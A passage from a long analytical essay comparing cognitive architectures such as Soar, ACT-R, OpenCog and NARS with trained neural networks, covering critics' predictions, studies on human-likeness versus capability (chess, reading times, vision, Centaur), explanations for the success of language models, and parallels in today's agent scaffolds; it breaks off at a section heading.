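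In his 2012 chapter *Perception Processing for General Intelligence*, Goertzel called the gap between symbolic and neural representations perhaps the key obstacle to human-level AI, and proposed a "tight" integration of OpenCog with a deep learning system. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained that passing inputs and outputs was not enough for cognitive synergy, because components can share unfinished work only if they represent it in the same form. He faulted Soar for treating a neural network as a separate box that handled perception and had no effect on how Soar represented knowledge. By this standard, a language model that sends a sum to a calculator and gets back a number is also only loosely integrated with it.

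A proof checker comes closer to what Goertzel wanted. Lean can report where a half-finished proof goes wrong, and a language model can then repair that step and try again, so the two exchange unfinished work in a common language. Goertzel also acknowledged in 2023 that a knowledge graph shared between a language model and its tools could be a simple form of cognitive synergy. If the best results come to depend on such exchanges, he could reasonably claim some credit. But the language model would still control the process, and he had said that such systems would not reach the human level.

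Wang preferred a hybrid in which NARS did the core reasoning, though he was willing to let it use a language model as a source of knowledge and as an interface. Temple University's *Exploring Artificial General Intelligence with Professor Pei Wang* (2025) also presents NARS as a possible complement to deep learning. In most of today's agents, the language model does the reasoning and uses symbolic programs as tools, a design Wang would hardly have accepted as his own in 2023.

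### Hits and misses

| Who and when | Claim | What it covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2015 | Poor internal representations will make deep networks hard to combine with other methods | A network inside a larger system | Partly true |
| Rohrer, 2016 | Deep networks can't plan or switch context well | A network alone | True then, false now |
| Wang and Li, 2016 | A fixed mapping is less general than learning that never stops | A network alone | Partly true |
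| Langley, 2017 | Without research on how aspects of intelligence interact, AI may never gain human breadth | AI research as a whole | False |
| Goertzel on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2020 | Current deep networks will never get anywhere near AGI | A network alone | False |
| The same interview | Size will not bring understanding | Scaling without new ideas | Untestable |
| Wang, 2023 | Language models are probably no use for problems beyond the human consensus | A network with reinforcement learning | False |
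| Goertzel, 2023 | No kind of transformer will reason at the level of PhD research | A network with tools | False in mathematics |
| Goertzel, 2023 | Complex long-term goals need a much deeper integration of memory | A network with tools and memory | False for goals that people set |
| Goertzel, 2023 | Only a different architecture will thoroughly cure false statements | A network with small changes | True so far |
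| Wang, 2025 | Language models can't acquire real rules of inference | A network with reinforcement learning and search | Partly true |
| Marcus in The New York Times, 2025 (an ally) | More data helps only to a degree | Scaling without new ideas | Partly true |

The critics were most accurate about how networks work. Networks are still fragile, still make things up, and still learn little that lasts once their training is over. The critics went wrong mostly when they inferred from a real flaw that networks would remain unable to do some task. Models can compensate by checking their work for errors and by keeping notes when they can't update their weights. Goertzel had described early versions of both remedies by 2023, but he badly underestimated how well they would work.

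Neither claim about scaling is plainly false so far, but that is partly luck, since no company relied on size alone. Goertzel and Wang made nine of the twelve claims. They were unusually willing to make definite claims, so the table is a better guide to their judgement than to the judgement of cognitive architecture builders as a whole.

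## Do systems that resemble people more also perform better?

Goertzel and Wang often treated the ways neural networks differ from people as limits on what the networks could do. Newell assumed a similar link between resemblance and ability when he argued for fitting programs to human data. Studies of chess, reading, vision and decision-making now provide evidence about both resemblance and ability in the same systems.

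If psychological fidelity were necessary for high capability, no very capable system would work or behave unlike a person. If it were sufficient, making a system more human-like would be enough to make it more capable. It might be neither, and fidelity and capability might still rise together over some range. These studies test Newell's assumption only in part, because none of them measures general intelligence and resemblance means something different in each.

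### Chess

*Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described a program that chose moves somewhat as a person does. It considered only moves that served a goal, such as controlling the centre of the board, and looked ahead from those. A competent player could easily beat it.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov thirty years after the deadline in Simon and Newell's forecast, searched on a quite different scale. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that a person examines about two positions a second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give these figures for their machines:

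| Machine | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1988 | About 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 50–100 million | Lost to Kasparov, 2–4 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million on average | Beat Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 machine could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, compared with about 360 for a person. It typically explored every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately.

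Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that the original idea was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine became a thousand times faster. But the designers also learned from human players. When Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought in a correspondence match, they saw that he had looked much further ahead than the machine. They therefore made its successors follow forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, well beyond the normal depth, although this reduced Deep Blue's search depth everywhere else by about two moves. Between the two Kasparov matches, they spent most of their time on how Deep Blue judged positions. They increased the number of features it could recognise from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, partly because of weaknesses they had noticed in games against grandmasters.

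Deep Blue and the 1958 program are hard to compare fairly, because no computer of that time could have searched as Deep Blue did. Human-like selectivity may have been the best option then. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon were also among the inventors of alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the result. Deep Blue's chips used a version of it.

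In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero was closer to a person in that respect, but it had learned chess entirely by playing against itself and still examined thousands of positions for each one a person would. A machine can evidently beat the best human players without searching the way they do.

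### Reading times

Chess programs give only a rough idea of fidelity, because nobody in these studies compared their moves with people's. Research on reading has a much more exact measure, called surprisal. The surprisal of a word *w* is

S(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

where P is the probability that a language model gives the word. Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor examined the". If the model gives "patient" a probability of 1/2, its surprisal is 1 bit. If it gives "piano" a probability of 1/1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits. People generally take longer over words with higher surprisal, so a model whose expectations resemble a reader's should predict where the reader slows down.

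Several studies between 2018 and 2021 found that language models better at predicting text were also better at predicting reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with larger models. They tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

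Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple facts, such as each word's length and position in the sentence. They then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved. In all three families and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved the predictions most, and surprisal from each larger model improved them less. Five of the six trends were statistically significant.

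The larger models matched human readers worst on nouns, adjectives and especially names, which they predicted too easily. A model trained on thousands of articles about a politician will give the surname a much higher probability after the first name than a reader who has never heard of the politician would. Oh and Schuler also cite work by Kuribayashi and colleagues, who got a better match by restricting how much of the earlier text a model could use. This fits Newell's point that the mind's structure is most visible in its limits.

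It was still unclear whether model size or training data caused the poorer fit to human reading times. The OPT models predicted both text and reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, even though they had an estimated twelve times as much training data. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and then diverged from human expectations. Oh concluded that the huge amount of training data was mainly responsible, although a model also had to be large enough to form human-like expectations.

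### Vision

Image recognition shows a similar reversal. In the early 2010s, Yamins and colleagues found that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much like neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for this task. The network matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses. For some years afterwards, more accurate networks also tended to be more brain-like, and their mistakes became more like people's.

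Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that the trend had since reversed. One of their sources was Brain-Score, a public benchmark that measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from neurons. The best scores rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks scored lower.

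Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of networks on other recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of a picture. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people at recognising objects and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02, released in 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a network from 2019.

To compare the networks with people, the researchers asked players of an online game to mark the parts of a picture that were most useful for recognising the object. The networks whose decisions depended on the same parts were not the most accurate. More accurate networks often relied on backgrounds or even watermarks, which help with internet photographs but matter less to people.

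The reversal concerns the networks that matched biology best at each level of accuracy, so it doesn't mean that every improvement in accuracy makes a network less brain-like. Among the more accurate networks, neither size nor type of design explained which ones matched the neurons better. Linsley and colleagues also improved the match by training networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked. So deep networks can be made more like primates, but this no longer happens automatically as they get more accurate.

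### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to train a capable system to match people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes its training data, Psych-101, which covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The dataset records each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, and each choice.

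Binz and colleagues then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and adjusted only new ones that they added, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

The scores below are based on the probability that a model gave to what people actually chose. Lower is better:

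| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice of three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Psychologists had built these 14 models for particular kinds of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

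The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models, because researchers usually fit such models to each person separately, but here each model used one set of parameter values for everyone. In the three-option task, the cognitive model used values from a two-option task and did only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 1.10. But this unfairness can't explain why Centaur also beat the original Llama in every test.

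After training, Centaur matched human behavior a good deal more closely, but its scores on ordinary AI benchmarks stayed about the same, with a few improving.

### Does Centaur use the task?

People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict many of them without knowing the task. Some critics suspected that Centaur was doing this. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task.

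Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when they removed the instructions. It also did so when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, which it did not follow. When they left only the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks.

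This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Centaur's task was to predict a person's answers, and the text clearly showed that the person was not answering "J" every time, so ignoring the instruction to do so was a sensible way to predict well. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

A broader test has since produced evidence against the shortcut theory. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed different kinds of information in 27 experiments (this is Nick Oh, not Byung-Doh Oh, who worked on reading times). Without the full instructions, eight of these models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced what people had seen and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than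 guessing. They did even worse with only the history of choices.

The models relied on the details of the task. Some of the drop might have come from the odd wording of the altered text, which was not in their training data, and none of these models was Centaur. Past choices alone were not enough on average, but they were in some of the tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

### Predicting people and acting like them

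A model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right most of the time. But if the model plays the game itself, it will stay with the same machine after the change.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Centaur. When Centaur played a game of this kind using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. A version of Llama without the psychology training adapted more normally, though it predicted less accurately. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model instead of people, so it is not the best test of how closely Centaur resembles people. Centaur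 also made far more mistakes than people in a card-sorting test that was not part of its training.

The evidence conflicts on another game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's average score and amount of exploration in this game were both close to people's. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not change its behaviour with the number of turns as people do, a difference that an average score may not show.

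According to a news report quoted in *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. ACT-R has limits on memory and response time built into its design, but Centaur has only learned from examples of them, so it can exceed them in an unfamiliar situation.

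### Does prediction explain anything?

Several critics argue that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could learn almost any data with regular patterns, including data unrelated to thinking. Roberts and Pashler similarly complained that a good fit is unimpressive if a model could have fitted almost anything.

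In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues gave other language models information about how one of Binz and colleagues' tasks worked, without training them on the task. Some of these models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A system can therefore achieve a similar fit without being designed to work like a mind.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur does only one task, completing a text, in all 160 experiments. This seems too strict, because a person who reads instructions and presses keys could also count as doing one task throughout if the description is abstract enough.

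Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, but they partly anticipated the objection in their original paper. They presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and showed how psychologists might use it to find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when there was no tie. A revised rule that combined both considerations was easy to understand and fitted the data as well as Centaur.

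That was a single example, but *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) has since tried the idea on a larger scale. AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants, and the researchers then tested those theories on ten experiments with real people. They report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. If so, Centaur's simulations are useful despite their flaws, although the explanation still comes from the theories that researchers or other programs build with its help.

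Oh and Gobet similarly value such models mainly for estimating how predictable people are in an experiment, so that psychologists can judge how much a theory could still improve.

### More capable models, less human choices

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that companies had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. They tested how closely each matched human responses using Psych-201, a dataset they collected of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people.

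This further training makes a model much more useful, but it made nearly every model worse at predicting people. The average effect was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for instruction-following models. The effect was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then removes them. In one series of models, the gap between the base and instruction-following versions grew with each generation, from 0.02 to 0.16.

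Base models, however, became better at predicting people's choices from one generation to the next, the opposite of the trend for reading times. A likely reason is that predicting a choice requires interpreting the experiment, which more capable models do better. When a model has far more world knowledge than a reader, its surprisal is a poor guide to where the reader will slow down.

Further training doesn't have to reduce a model's fidelity to human behavior. Centaur, a further-trained model, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 experiments that were not in its training data. The effect depends on whether the training rewards the best answer or the answer a person would give.

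### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated?

Deep Blue, the most accurate image networks and the reasoning models are all evidence against the idea that a system must resemble people to be highly capable. They excel at their tasks but resemble people less than some weaker systems do, at least on the measures researchers used. General intelligence might still require some human-like property that nobody has measured. But anyone who believes this has to name the property and give a reason to think it is needed, because a system's overall fit to human data is not a reliable sign of its ability.

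Predicting people's choices as well as Centaur does is not enough to make a system more capable. Oh and Gobet found that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could predict the choices of new people in familiar experiments as well as Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many. This did not give the small model the abilities of a large one, and they note that training a model to imitate people can weaken its unrelated skills. Newell could fairly object that he wanted to reproduce the mind's structure, not just its choices. None of these systems has that structure, so his claim that the right structure would be enough remains untested.

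At first, systems often become more like people as they get better at a task. A program that can barely recognise a dog can't make human-like judgements about dogs, so almost any improvement will bring it closer to people. Once it is good at the task, further progress may come from knowledge or methods that people lack. This would explain why the relation reversed in reading and vision, although it doesn't predict exactly where the reversal occurs.

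Centaur also suggests that researchers can reverse Newell's order, in which the match to people comes first and capability second. Binz and colleagues started with a capable system and added much of the match in five days. Capability also seems to help a system match people in unfamiliar situations. The models in Oh and Gobet's work were almost equally good at predicting people in experiments they had been trained on, but on 18 new experiments, the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

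## Why did general capability come from trained models instead?

A language model can help with a contract, a computer program and a recipe, while even the best Soar and ACT-R agents have handled only the kinds of task their builders prepared them for. Some people say the architectures lacked knowledge, could not form new concepts, used computing power poorly or copied human limits, or that their builders tested them in the wrong way. Defenders of the architectures add that they were underfunded. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it helps to look for cases where they predict different results.

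### Knowledge that people had to write

An architecture contains no knowledge of any task until someone supplies it. In *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, Langley describes an agent that delivered packages by car in a simplified, simulated city. It ran on ICARUS, an architecture he helped develop, and needed 70 concepts and 41 skills. One concept, being aligned with a lane, meant that the car was in the lane and within 0.05 radians (about three degrees) of its direction. The simulator gave the agent a list of nearby objects with their distances and angles, so it did not have to find the lane in a camera image. Langley was confident that ICARUS, Soar and ACT-R made such agents much quicker to program, though he acknowledged that nobody had directly compared the amount of code. Even if he was right, someone still had to write new concepts for every new kind of work.

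Researchers call the difficulty of encoding knowledge by hand the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2006), a budget document from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes hand-encoded knowledge as "expensive and error prone to produce".

If the bottleneck was the main problem, systems that acquire knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules should be much broader. Language models fit this prediction very well. The Cyc project has taken the opposite approach since 1984, paying people to write down common-sense facts and rules. It has collected millions of them without producing a general intelligence. But Cyc isn't a perfect test, since *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* notes that the project makes no claims about general intelligence.

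DARPA already saw text as a way around the bottleneck in 2006. It planned systems that would use prior knowledge to guide their learning from large volumes of text. Language models start with no such knowledge, so DARPA was right about the source but overestimated how much prior knowledge a machine needed to learn from it.

### Concepts that nobody defined

More text would not have helped Soar much if it could not represent what the text described. In 2017 Langley observed that production systems learn mostly by combining existing symbols into new responses, and seldom create new concepts. ICARUS could not have a goal unless its long-term memory contained a matching concept, so nobody could tell the driving agent to avoid potholes until someone had defined what a pothole was. A later version could define some new terms, but Langley thought the problem needed much more work.

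He gave the example of a story that would be hard for architectures to process. John wants a raise, and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. The story never mentions blackmail, so a reader has to assume several things that it leaves out, but a production rule normally applies only if all its conditions match.

A neural network doesn't need a programmer to define its concepts. Training adjusts its internal numbers until they represent whatever helps it to predict. OthelloGPT, for example, came to represent a board that nobody had described to it. If this explanation is right, better statistical learning should lead to much broader abilities. Langley, however, thought that improvements in statistical techniques were unlikely to extend what architectures could do, and that such learning probably played only a minor role in intelligence,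 since people share it with rats, pigeons and insects.

He was wrong about the role of statistical learning in machine intelligence, but he may have been right about cognitive architectures. In Soar, for example, reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers attached to existing rules, so a better way to adjust them would not give the agent a concept it lacked. If so, the problem was that the architectures used statistical learning to choose among structures that came from elsewhere, while a neural network uses it to build its structures.

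This explanation and the previous one are closely linked, but I put more weight on learning. Large amounts of text were available to everyone by 2010, but only some kinds of program could use it.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within slightly more time than a typical project takes, a method that can use much more of it moves ahead.

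Sutton's examples include chess, where many researchers had tried to use human understanding and were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov. In a passage quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research* that applies more directly to cognitive architectures, he argues that the contents of minds are far too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

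A faster computer lets Soar run the same rules more quickly and search further ahead, but it gives Soar no new knowledge of the world. Developers can use extra computation to train a larger neural network on more data, which usually makes it better at a wide range of tasks. The gap in capability between the two has widened as computing power has grown, as Sutton's explanation predicts.

One good objection to the argument is that cheaper computation explains only a small part of the growth in training. DARPA's *µBRAIN* states that the amount of computation needed to train the largest AI systems has grown tenfold each year. At that rate, it grows 100,000-fold in five years. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same money buys less than six times as much after five. The rest of the growth must have come mainly from much larger budgets and chips designed for the purpose. Companies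 chose to spend that money because the results were already good.

Human knowledge also mattered more than one might think from a quick reading of Sutton. Deep Blue used thousands of chess features that its designers had chosen, and language models learn from text that people wrote. But the attempt to turn knowledge into rules by hand failed.

I think the most serious objection is that the lesson is much easier to apply in hindsight. Soar's universal weak method was a general method based on search, and OpenCog's evolutionary learning could use as much computation as anyone gave it. Someone who accepted Sutton's argument in 1990 could still have bet on either kind of method. The argument favours methods that keep improving with more computation, but researchers usually have to scale a method up to find out whether it does.

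### Human limits and small experiments

Some of the architectures deliberately copied human weaknesses. Langley describes sequential bottlenecks that limit people to one or a few mental operations at a time, and ACT-R has such a bottleneck because it fires one rule at a time. Perhaps an engineer should have left these limits out.

Built-in human limits may have held back particular agents, but they explain little of the difference between cognitive architectures and trained models. Soar has fewer of these limits than ACT-R, yet it has not become a general intelligence. OpenCog and NARS were never meant to reproduce human reaction times or forgetting, and they got no further. Language models are also limited, since they produce their answers one token at a time.

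The way builders tested their architectures is a somewhat better candidate explanation. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 projects that used the 84 architectures in their review, or about eleven each. More than a third were psychological experiments, in which success meant matching human data. The rest included games, robots, language processing and virtual characters. Few of the architectures had been developed outside universities.

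These experiments hardly overlapped. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of discs is moved between pegs, was the only task that even a handful of architectures had reproduced, and they had not used the same human data. So a new architecture could succeed on its own experiments without anyone learning whether it was better than the last one. Abilities that are harder to test in a small experiment got less attention, and only 7 of the 84 architectures supported any kind of creativity.

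But narrow testing was just as common elsewhere. In his earlier paper, Langley complained that most of AI had split into subfields, such as computer vision and computational linguistics, whose researchers cared little about generality. Trained models came out of those same subfields. Researchers there did have shared tests, which made it easy to see which methods were improving. Predicting the next word also turned out to be a broad test, because the next word may depend on grammar, chemistry or someone's motives. Poor evaluation probably slowed the architecture builders down and hid their lack of progress, but it can't be the main reason they failed.

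### DARPA's attempt, and why it ended

The best defence of cognitive architectures is that nobody ever built one with a large team and budget. In 2005 DARPA seemed about to try with its programme on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which was meant to combine psychology and neuroscience with traditional AI. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) reports that eight teams produced designs in the first phase. The University of Maryland's team wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities, and chose not to give it a large store of initial knowledge.

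DARPA's director, Tony Tether, thought the time was right. Wired's *Why was Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scrapped?* (2007), which despite its title is about the end of BICA, quotes an interview in which he said that computers would soon approach the density of a human brain. "What we're missing is the architecture," he said, which is almost the opposite of Sutton's view.

The first phase cost about $9.5 million. Coughlin (2007) reported in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* that the second phase never began. It was supposed to spend $50 million to $100 million over five years building and testing the designs. DARPA's spokeswoman cited "changing priorities" and said the agency reviewed its programmes every 18 months in light of resources and technical progress. Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist on the project, called the decision "pretty devastating", but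 conceded that progress would have been hard to measure. One idea for measuring it was to train the software on one video game and test it on another.

DARPA had planned a better test, a "cognitive decathlon" in which brain-inspired systems would compete with traditional AI on separate skills such as visual perception and memory. Mueller (2010), who designed it, writes that DARPA cancelled BICA before his team could put the test into practice. BICA therefore ended without any evidence about whether its designs worked.

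A shortage of money may have contributed. Congress cut DARPA's cognitive computing budget for 2007 by $41 million, according to DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2007), though the document doesn't connect the cut with BICA. But money may not have been the only cause. According to the same document, the budget for the group of learning programmes that included BICA was due to rise from $22 million in 2006 to $47 million in 2009. DARPA was planning to spend more on machine learning, though not on BICA's approach to it.

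### Would more money have changed the result?

The difference in spending later became very large. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is probably about what the whole second phase of BICA would have cost. Research on combining symbols with networks still gets far less. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) lists about $47 million over four years for a DARPA programme of this kind.

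These figures support a modest version of the defence. Nobody has spent billions of dollars on a cognitive architecture, so failure on a small budget doesn't prove that one would have failed on a large budget. The effort was also spread thinly across perhaps three hundred architectures.

Even with the money, writing rules by hand would probably not have produced general intelligence. Suppose a thousand occupations each needed as many rules as TacAir-Soar's pilots, about 8,000. At an hour per rule, all eight million would take roughly 4,000 working years, or $800 million at $200,000 a year. Large AI companies could afford that today, and presumably would pay it if they expected to get general intelligence. But people can't state much of what they know, such as how they recognise a face. The rules would also have to work together, and the agent would still be helpless in situations nobody had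 foreseen.

Neural networks showed promise before they attracted large investments. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two consumer graphics cards to train a network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Investors could see that networks kept improving as they were made larger and trained on more data. Soar never gave investors a comparable result. For example, what R1-Soar learned from configuring one computer order hardly helped it with others.

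Some of the relevant research was well funded. DARPA budgeted about $485 million for cognitive computing from 2005 to 2007. Much of this went to projects such as robot navigation, but about $130 million went to the part that included the Personalized Assistant that Learns, an attempt to build an integrated assistant for military commanders. Architecture builders disagreed about how much money mattered, and the AGI-09 respondents expected even a huge increase to save only a few years. I think the architectures stayed small because they received less funding, in large part because their results were poor.

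### What people could have known at the time

It is easy to be unfair to these researchers in hindsight, because evidence for the different explanations arrived decades apart.

| Explanation | Known by 1990 | Known by 2010 | Clear only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Newell's group had given up on writing very large rule sets by hand | DARPA wanted machines to learn from text instead | Predicting text can supply broad knowledge |
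| Learning | Chunking depended on symbols the agent already had | Most new architectures added other methods to symbols | Networks can learn useful concepts in almost any field |
| Computation | Computers were getting steadily cheaper | Deep search had beaten the world chess champion | Networks keep improving through enormous increases in training |
| Human limits | The mind's structure shows most clearly in its failures | Designs without human limits were not general either | More accurate networks can become less like people |
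| Evaluation | Newell had criticised isolated experiments | BICA had ended before anyone used its common test | Models developed with narrow tests became broad |

By 1990 the builders of cognitive architectures had good reason to worry about how their systems would acquire knowledge. Newell's group had already met the problem, yet Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that interest in symbolic architectures was particularly strong from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. That interest was reasonable, since Soar's designers hoped that chunking and instruction would solve the problem, and nobody had a better way to build a general system.

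By 2010 there was much more reason to doubt that cognitive architectures would lead to general intelligence. *Integrated cognitive architectures* (2009), a survey of the leading designs, concluded that none had fully achieved human-level intelligence, though it still saw promising directions. Langley had also admitted that success was not guaranteed, and defended the approach partly by arguing that humans were the only working example. Even so, a careful observer would have had little reason to expect that training models to predict text would succeed instead.

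Even in 2016, Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their review because it mainly solved practical problems and did not offer a unified framework, though they expected it to play some role in future architectures. *The computational evolution of cognitive architectures* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) covers the field from its early logic-based programs to recent designs that combine the older methods with deep learning.

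## Which parts of today's agent scaffolds did cognitive architectures anticipate?

The agents that companies now build around language models have a repeating cycle, a store of current information, lasting records, saved skills and helpers for subproblems. Soar has all of these in some form, and had most of them in the 1980s. This resemblance may be only weak evidence of anticipation, because any program that acts over many steps needs a loop and some storage. The evidence would be stronger if the scaffolds also used specific mechanisms from the older designs, such as ACT-R's activation formula, and strongest if the builders of those designs had predicted what language-model agents would need.

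### The decision cycle and CoALA

Many agents use a loop introduced by ReAct in 2022. The model writes a thought about the situation, chooses an action such as a web search, receives the result as text, and writes the next thought. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares this loop with the cycles of older architectures and finds that ReAct has no separate step for committing to an action. Soar's decision procedure commits the agent to one of the proposed operators, while a ReAct agent takes whatever action the model has just written.

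*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) connects cognitive architectures and language agents in a framework called CoALA. It starts from the fact that production systems began as rules for rewriting text. The rule XYZ → XWZ, for instance, replaces Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z. A language model also changes text, by adding a continuation Y to a prompt X. This gives the rule X → XY, except that many continuations are possible and the model assigns each a probability, P(Y | X). After "I went to the", it might give "market" 30% and "beach" 10%. On this view, a language model is a probabilistic production system that learned its rules from text instead of getting them from a programmer.

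If a language model is treated as a production system, prompting methods control which rules it applies. For example, a scaffold can make a model criticise its own work by having it append an answer to the question, then a criticism, then a better answer, which amounts to three productions in a fixed order. Production systems needed an architecture to control them, and Sumers and colleagues argue that language models do too. Their framework, CoALA, has a working memory and the three usual long-term memories (episodic, semantic and procedural), with procedural memory split between the model's weights and the agent's code. Besides acting on the outside world, an agent can retrieve something from long-term memory, reason about what is in working memory, or learn by writing to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes, evaluates and selects an action, then carries it out.

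CoALA provides a useful vocabulary, but its analogy between language models and production systems is loose. Any program that adds text to text would count as a production system in this sense. A programmer can read, test and delete a single Soar rule, but Sumers and colleagues concede that nobody can interpret a model's billions of parameters in that way.

CoALA also came after many of the agents it describes. Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote it, was already the first author of ReAct and Tree of Thoughts. Of the five agents CoALA compares in detail, only Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects actions. It has the model suggest several next steps in a puzzle, rate them and search through the promising ones, much as Soar looks ahead when operators tie. Three of the others only propose an action, and the fourth, a kitchen robot called SayCan, only evaluates a fixed list of 551 skills. Most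 of these early agents therefore had a loop like Soar's but did not compare alternatives.

### The context window and working memory

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to send it everything relevant each time. The model's context window, the text it can take in at once, therefore serves as working memory. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and the model's own responses, up to a million tokens with recent models.

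When the context window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, it then reloads up to five of the most recently changed files, but restores only the location of files over 5,000 tokens. Instructions that apply only to certain files are lost with the rest of the conversation, except for what the summary includes.

The context window serves as working memory, but nothing in its design keeps the contents consistent. Soar drops the conclusion that a block is clear as soon as someone puts a cup on it. In a context window, the sentence "the block is clear" would remain above a later report about the cup, and the model would have to work out whether the block is still clear. A summary might drop the old sentence or preserve it.

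### Generative Agents and the ranking of memories

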